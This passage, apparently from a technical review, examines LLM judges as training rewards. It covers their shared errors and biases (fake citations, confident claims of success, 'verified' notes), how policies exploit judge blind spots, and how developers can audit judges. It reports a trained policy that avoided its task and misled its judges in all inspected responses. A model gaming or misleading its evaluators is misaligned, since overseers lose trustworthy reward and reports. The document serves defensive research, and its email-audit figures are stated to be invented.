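Much of that improvement may come from having fewer ties. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the prompts with a single score and on 4.5% with the average of eight. If the right response had always been one of two tied leaders, breaking ties by coin toss would have given an accuracy of about 82% for the single score and 84% for the average. These figures assume the most that coin tosses could have added, but they show that a ten-point gain doesn't have to mean much better judgement.

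Ties matter in training because GRPO gives tied responses the same advantage. A finer scale can break ties without extra votes, because it lets the judge record differences that a coarse scale hides. When Subramanian had Opus 5.5 score groups of 16 responses from 1 to 6, an average of 10.2 responses shared the top score, and a random pick from those would have been correct 67.3% of the time. When the same model scored from 1 to 100, an average of 1.9 shared the top score, and a random pick would have been correct 90.7% of the time.

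### Votes from different judges

In *OSReward*, a majority vote among the top three judges, which come from different developers, added about one point to an accuracy of just under 90%, at several times the cost. If the judges' errors were independent, the vote would have raised accuracy to about 97%.

The top judges' verdicts agreed with a kappa of about 0.71. For judges that are right about 89% of the time, this implies that a second judge also makes roughly a third of the first judge's errors, compared with about a ninth if the judges were independent. The estimate is close to the 30% calculated earlier from the overlap on RuVerBench, although that study stresses how much judges differ and *OSReward* stresses how much they agree. Both descriptions are fair, because judges make enough separate errors for a second judge to help find cases to review, but share too many for a vote to correct.

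*OSReward* also reports that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the records. This is weak evidence that the judges are reliable, because there are only two possible verdicts, and a pool with one judge that passes everything and one that fails everything would reach 100%. Using the pool would still require knowing which judge to believe on each record.

Judges seem to share an error even more widely when one of them makes it with confidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheaper and faster versions of their families, on 5,003 human-labeled items such as learners' essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Where the decision model Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50.3%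 expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Stronger versions of the three LLM judges repeated the same errors, and more reasoning didn't change the result. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an LLM. Even when they used the labels to choose the best cut-off for uncertainty, passing these verdicts to the stronger LLMs was at most 1.7 points more accurate than using the best single judge for every case.

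Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Others may come from rating conventions the judges weren't told about. On the learners' essays, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters made allowances for learners. If so, adding that convention to the prompt could help more than using a stronger model or adding another vote.

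### Errors that strength doesn't remove

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong verdicts. A *judgment error* happens when a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to assess a response, for example when it accepts that the square root of 36 is 7. A *judgment bias* is a consistent reaction to something irrelevant, such as length, a confident tone or a citation. The paper tests for bias by changing the irrelevant feature while keeping the response's quality the same, and it counts only cases the judge originally got right.

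A more capable model should make fewer judgment errors, but it can have the same biases as a weaker one. In one of Subramanian's tests, adding a fake book reference to the worse of two answers changed 31% of Haiku 5.5's verdicts and 31% of those from Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry tone changed 69% of Haiku's verdicts and 91% of Opus's. The prompt instructed the judges to put correctness first, though a judge might reasonably mark down an angry reply. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 each compared the angry versions with the originals and judged the content unchanged in at least 83% of them.

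When LLMs judge agents, their most damaging bias is probably trust in the agent's own account. In *OSReward*, two thirds of all errors were verdicts that accepted an incomplete task, and this was the most common error for every judge. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5–7%. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success can therefore fool several judges at once, in which case neither a vote among them nor repeated votes from one of them would catch the error.

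Stronger models resist direct manipulation better. Subramanian told the evaluator, in a note added to each wrong answer, that someone had verified it. The note reversed 77.3% of correct verdicts from Qwen3.5-4B run without reasoning, 2.3% from Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6, and 0.4% from Opus 5.5. However, the note's wording was fixed, while a policy in training can try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that work.

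### How the judges of late 2026 compare

Each prompt in the Precise IF part of RewardBench 2 comes with four responses, only one of which meets the prompt's exact constraint. Subramanian measured scores of 48% for Haiku 5.5 and 62% for GPT-5.6, both without reasoning, and 81% for Opus 5.5 with reasoning. The sample probably included only about 27 of these prompts, so Opus's lead over GPT-5.6 is about five prompts, and reasoning may account for some of it.

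Lail and Markham tested 159 Precise IF prompts, nearly the full set, and found much lower scores. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose correctly on 34.0%. Telling it to focus on explicit constraints made no clear difference when it scored each response once (32.1%), but accuracy was 48.8% when it scored each response eight times. GPT-5.4 scored each response separately and got no credit for ties, while GPT-5.6 saw all four responses together, so the difference between GPT-5.4's 34% and GPT-5.6's 62% doesn't measure progress from one version to the next.

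Subramanian also tested judges on 60 prompts from IFEval, whose constraints code can check. Each judge scored 16 responses per prompt and succeeded if its top-scoring response met the constraints. Choosing at random would succeed 55.3% of the time. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 71.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 82.0% without reasoning and 84.6% with it, and Opus 5.5 87.5%. Even the best judge ranked a non-compliant response first on about one prompt in eight. Code supplied the labels, so a correct rule checker would make no mistakes on this test.

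How much of the gap remains depends on what the judge is measured against. On research reports in RuVerBench, the best judge already matched people in June 2026, but on IF-RewardBench people still did better, especially at ranking responses. Even Opus 5.5 does worse than code at checking hard constraints. On helpfulness ratings, moving from Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 did not narrow the gap.

Newer LLM judges of web agents have higher precision. In the 2025 study *AgentRewardBench*, at least 30% of the runs that LLM judges marked as successful were failures. When Subramanian ran newer judges on part of the same benchmark, the share was 19% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 11% for Opus 5.5. Some of this gain comes from stricter judging, since Opus passed only 54% of the runs that had succeeded. Haiku 5.5 also reached 11%, but it passed only 35% of the successful runs.

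Most of these results for the newest judges come from tests where the judge chooses between responses. A judge can do well on such tests and still miss many violations. Subramanian's comparison doesn't report how often Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 catches a violation of a single constraint, and it doesn't include Claude Fable 5. For GPT-6, it cites an earlier test with a JudgeBench score of 93.1%, the same as for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, but that test doesn't measure missed violations either.

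### Stronger policies are harder to judge

The policy also changes, and Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked responses from stronger models less accurately, probably because those responses were better and more alike. The judge without reference answers in Gupta and Joshi's survey, mentioned earlier, showed the same decline to a greater degree. In IF-RewardBench, longer lists of constraints also made judging harder, and developers tend to give stronger policies more demanding instructions.

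A better judge can therefore catch a smaller share of violations as training proceeds. Suppose the old judge catches 90% of obvious violations and 30% of subtle ones, and a new judge catches 95% and 45%. At first, two thirds of the policy's violations are obvious, so the old judge catches 70% of them and the new one would catch 78%. Training then removes most of the obvious violations, until three quarters of those that remain are subtle. The new judge now catches only 58%, less than the old judge did at the start, although it is better at catching both kinds.

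A test on stored responses would still show 78%. To find out whether an upgraded judge is still more accurate as the policy improves, a developer needs to run both the old and upgraded judges on new responses from the current policy, with new reference labels, and repeat the test as the policy changes.

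## Deciding whether the judge is good enough to train against

Every LLM judge described so far makes errors, so a developer has to decide whether a judge is accurate enough to train against. The decision depends on the false-pass and false-rejection rates, which determine how clearly the reward separates good responses from bad ones, and on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

### How errors weaken the reward

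Let $a$ be the judge's false-pass rate, $b$ its false-rejection rate, and $t$ the reward a response deserves, which is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. A bad response passes with probability $a$ and a good one with probability $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

$$E[\text{reward}]=a+(1-a-b)\,t=a+J\,t$$

The factor $J=1-a-b$ is Youden's J, the difference in average reward between good and bad responses. The constant $a$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

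For the MATH-500 error rates given earlier, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the rule checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the LLM verifier. The LLM verifier therefore preserves only about half the difference a perfect checker would give.

GRPO also divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage is then $J/\sigma$ higher for good responses than for bad ones. The table applies this formula to the MATH-500 rates, assuming large groups.

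| Checker | J | Gap when 50% of answers are correct | Gap when 20% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Rule checker | 0.896 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| LLM verifier | 0.502 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On hard prompts, a perfect checker passes few answers, so each correct one gets a large advantage. The LLM verifier also passes a third of the wrong answers, which shrinks the advantage of the correct ones.

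Suppose the policy writes a group of eight answers, only one of them correct, and the judge passes the correct answer and one wrong one. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Both passing answers get an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, so the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct one. Without the false pass, the correct answer would have an advantage of 2.65. At the LLM verifier's error rates, a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones would contain 2.4 false passes on average, and most of the reinforcement would go to wrong answers.

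The policy can still learn from a judge that passes some wrong answers if the kind of wrong answer it passes varies, because any particular mistake is then penalised more often than it is rewarded.

### Random errors and errors the policy can learn

Rad and colleagues analysed random errors, meaning errors that depend only on whether the response is good. In their model, bad responses die out if J is above zero, and the errors affect only how fast the policy learns. Bad responses take over if J is below zero, and at exactly zero the policy drifts without improving. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with randomly flipped rewards, the policy improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative, as predicted.

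Real training runs stop early, however, so slower learning can still mean a worse policy. In that experiment by Gupta and Joshi, at a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. Many runs also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, and then even unlimited training may not close the gap.

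J doesn't measure whether errors are random. Suppose two judges each pass 10% of wrong answers and reject the same share of correct ones, so they have the same J. Judge A passes any wrong answer with a probability of 10%, so every kind of wrong answer earns 0.1 on average. Judge B passes every wrong answer that has a particular feature, which 10% of them have at the start of training. A wrong answer with that feature earns at least as much as a correct one, and it may be much easier to write. If the policy learns to include the feature every time, Judge B's false-pass rate rises to 100%, and any false rejections then make J negative.

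### Training runs that tolerated errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how many wrong rewards training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and reversed the test results for every response in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the run with correct rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it fell substantially. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true losses could be larger.

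Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. This is a mild error because, if it happens with probability $p$, the average update is still $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. An LLM judge is more likely to misjudge only some responses in a group, which changes their ranking. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for 10% of individual responses, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. When they reversed 10% of individual test results, it fell to 0.854.

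They also replaced the tests with LLM judges that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The table gives each policy's score on the real tests.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | – |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Training with the 30-billion-parameter judge lowered the policy's score by about three points. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked early and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges passed over 90% of the responses that deserved to pass, so recall didn't predict this difference. The smaller judge had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the responses it passed should have failed.

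The experiments by Plesner and colleagues don't fully support their paper's title. They ran each judge only once and evaluated the policies on 90 problems. They measured each judge on the outputs of its own policy, so they can't tell which difference between the judges mattered. They also don't establish a minimum accuracy for a judge. The experiments with artificial errors redrew those errors each time a prompt came up, so they don't cover errors that a judge makes consistently.

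### Training runs that errors ruined

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested persistent blind spots by building them into an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. The models trained with this checker, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, started at about 20% accuracy and could reach 90% with correct rewards.

Random errors and persistent false rejections mostly delayed learning. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English caused only a delay, because the policies learned to avoid the rejections (Qwen answered in Chinese). Persistent false passes did lasting damage: when the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and accuracy leveled off well below normal.

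The worst damage came from false passes tied to certain wording. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% with one such error and 0.6% with another. With the first error, the policy could use the rewarded wording and still work out the sum. With the second, the rewarded wording was part of a style of answer that gave a made-up result instead of the working.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a feature's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses with the feature would have received from a perfect checker. If the feature is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative, training tends to collapse. If the conditional advantage is positive, training tends to stall. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage usually fade away.

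One comparison shows why J measured before training can mislead. The original checker accepted answers close to the right number on either side, while a restricted version accepted wrong answers only above it or only below it. The restricted version accepted half the range of wrong answers, so it had fewer false passes at the start and a higher J, but it produced worse policies because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

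### Why the results differ

In their October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement among these findings to the kind of error. The studies that report high tolerance mainly used random errors. The collapses came from false passes that the policy could learn to produce.

Some persistent errors do little harm because the policy can't make them more frequent. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the original MBPP tests, which let some wrong programs through, and compared it with the same model trained on a much larger set of tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the policy trained on the larger set was only 0.2 points better on new problems, with a plausible gap of at most 0.75 points. The share of false passes didn't grow over 400 steps.

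Each weak test in that study let through a mistake on one particular task, so a model that learned to make that mistake got no reward for it on other tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this explanation and found that exploitation increased when the same mistake was rewarded on more prompts. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect, because a habit rewarded on one prompt could no longer carry over to others.

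LLM judges are more likely to have weaknesses that apply across prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met and found three errors, all about equally common: accepting partial fulfilment, treating something implied as stated, and accepting text that was only roughly on topic. A policy can exploit any of these on almost every prompt. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of the three was nearly the same for both judges.

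A J well above zero therefore does not make an LLM judge good enough to train against. In training runs from VerifyBench that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If those accuracies were measured on the benchmark's even split of correct and incorrect responses, 81% corresponds to a J of 0.62.

### Stronger judges as rewards

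The sevenfold difference in errors clearly affected training. In the medical runs described earlier, stronger models rejected a growing share of the newly gained credit when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, reaching 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

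The stronger judge couldn't make up for a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that when Mahmoud and colleagues had strong models compare answers without the rubric, those models chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubrics mainly rewarded completeness, and training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the *gold judge*, whose scores count as correct, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. These judges then supplied the rewards for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

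Policies exploited every non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their training rewards climbed to near the maximum, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from the gold judge kept rising, which looked like success.

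One of these policies had learned to avoid the task and mislead the judge, which it did in all 100 responses that Liu and colleagues inspected. It also fooled the gold judge, even after they rewrote that judge's instructions to target the behaviour. On a separate benchmark it fooled GPT-4.1, winning 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against its baseline. A developer who checked this run only with stronger LLM judges would have concluded that it had gone very well.

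Agreement measured before training didn't predict these outcomes. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given rubrics from the gold judge, had an agreement of 0.90 with the gold judge, but training with it led to falling gold scores. Gold scores rose in training with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had an agreement of 0.89.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether exploitation of a judge depends on the judge's ability or on how far that ability exceeds the policy's. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, in 12 pairings with judges of up to 8 billion parameters. The judges saw no reference answer and gave an immediate yes or no, and the training code converted their confidence into a reward between 0 and 1.

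The table shows six pairings with the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy. To compare judges, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it passed 80% of correct answers at the start of training. J is calculated at the same cut-off.

| Judge | J at the start | Wrong answers passed at the start | Wrong answers passed, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
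| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

All six judges started with a J well above zero, but none had improved the policy by step 150. The policy never gained more than four points on new problems in any of the 12 pairings. Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum.

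Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong answers later. A larger lead over the policy didn't protect a judge by itself. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter one had over the larger policy, but its policy exploited it 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to reliably separate the effect of a judge's initial ability from that of its lead over the policy.

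Judge errors caused only part of the lack of progress. Even with correct rewards, the smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, while the larger one gained 5.4. The judges were small, dated models working without reasoning or reference answers, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the best judges of late 2026.

### How many violations to label

Measuring error-detection recall requires enough real violations in the sample. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for a judge that catches 80% of violations, using Wilson's method, which works for small samples. The last two columns give the number of checks people would have to label to find that many violations.

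| Violations labelled | Interval for recall | Checks, if 10% are violations | Checks, if 4% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61–91% | 250 | 625 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 500 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 76–84% | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Labeling about 100 violations per type of constraint is a reasonable minimum for measuring a judge's recall. With only 25, a judge that misses one violation in ten is hard to distinguish from one that misses more than a third. The judge must catch at least 88 of 100 labeled violations for a developer to be fairly sure that its true recall is at least 80%.

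These intervals assume independent checks, so it's better to label one response to each of many prompts than many responses to a few. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight responses. With that correlation, 800 responses from 100 prompts would be worth only about 170 independent ones:

$$\frac{800}{1+(8-1)\times 0.53}\approx 170$$

The sample should also be random, because labelling only the outputs the judge flagged would not reveal the violations it missed, and labelling only the outputs on which two judges disagree would leave out the errors they share.

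### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a company wants to train a policy to answer customer emails. It takes 600 prompts from the training set and has the current policy write one reply to each, using the same settings as in training. Each prompt has five constraints, which makes 3,000 checks. As in VERIF, code checks the hard constraints, of which there are 1,200, and the LLM judge checks the other 1,800.

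The judge must run exactly as it will in training, with the same prompt, the same number of constraints per call and the same code for reading its verdicts. Two people label each of the 1,800 checks without seeing those verdicts, and a third settles disagreements. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends reporting the counts behind every error rate, as in this invented set of results:

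| Constraint type | Violations caught | Interval | Good responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 97 of 110 (88%) | 81–93% | 24 of 590 (4%) | 0.84 |
| Tone | 62 of 100 (62%) | 52–71% | 40 of 500 (8%) | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 34 of 40 (85%) | 71–93% | 18 of 460 (4%) | 0.81 |
| All | 193 of 250 (77%) | 72–82% | 82 of 1,550 (5%) | 0.72 |

The counts also prevent a common confusion about whether an error rate is a share of all verdicts or only of the unmet criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues list 10.3% false positives for GPT-4o-mini on medical criteria. Their percentages for agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100, so the 10.3% must be a share of all verdicts. If half of the criteria were unmet, the false-pass rate in the formula for J would be about 21%.

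The company set its limits before seeing the results. The lower end of the interval for violations caught must be at least 80%, and the judge may reject at most 10% of good responses. No study has established the right limits, so the company used its judgement. The limit on missed violations is stricter in practice because they do more lasting harm than rejected good responses.

The judge meets the limit for content but not for tone. The company could check tone in a separate call, rewrite the criterion, try a stronger judge or leave tone out of the reward. The result for conditional constraints is unclear because the sample contained only 40 violations. If the judge really catches 85% of such violations, showing that it meets the limit would take about 250 of them, or more than 3,000 checks. Improving the judge might take less work.

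Next, someone should read the 57 missed violations and look for features they share. A shared feature is dangerous if the policy could add it to replies on many prompts, especially if replies with it tend to be worse than replies without it. A judge that tends to miss violations with such a feature should fail the test even if its error rates are within the limits.

Deliberately bad responses can reveal weaknesses that the policy hasn't found yet. Ray generates them automatically, runs a stricter checker alongside the original and looks at the cases that only the original accepts. A stricter checker isn't always better, though, because it may be able to read fewer responses. In a small test by Ray, a stricter mathematics checker removed all ten false passes among 60 wrong answers, but the share of responses it could read fell from 90% to 76%.

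### Repeating the audit during training

The reward curve can't replace new labels. Suppose the share of responses the judge passes rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of those passes that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has gone up by a third, but correctly passed responses have fallen from 54% to 48% of all responses.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete training record can't, in general, reveal whether the judge accepted wrong responses. If the judge gives the same verdicts in one case where every accepted response is correct and another where some are wrong, the rewards, the updates and the resulting policy are also the same, so no analysis of the record can tell the cases apart. Only correctness labels from outside the training loop can distinguish them.

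Mahmoud and colleagues' measure of newly gained credit is a good basis for a repeated audit. Every 25 steps, they had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts and selected the criteria that the judge credited now but not at the previous check. They relied on LLMs to check this new credit, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people should check at least some of it and read some complete responses.

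In the email example, the company could set aside prompts for audits and label 100 newly credited constraints at each one. If 18 are wrong at the first audit, the 95% interval for the error rate is 12–27%. If 37 are wrong at the next, it is 28–47%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The company should stop training, go back to the last version of the policy that passed an audit, and fix the judge before continuing. It should also repeat the full test on a random sample from time to time, because the audits cover only credited constraints and can't measure how many good responses the judge rejects.

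Between audits, a signal that takes less work to measure can suggest when to check again. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns the rubric. In their runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the policy's true peak, while the training reward kept rising until the end. Moya and colleagues' proof implies that a signal like this can't guarantee detection.

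Developers can also use trusted labels during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, and most runs that would have stalled were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Moya and colleagues instead use labels on some of the accepted responses to adjust each update, so that the model becomes less likely to produce accepted errors and more likely to produce correct responses. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness.
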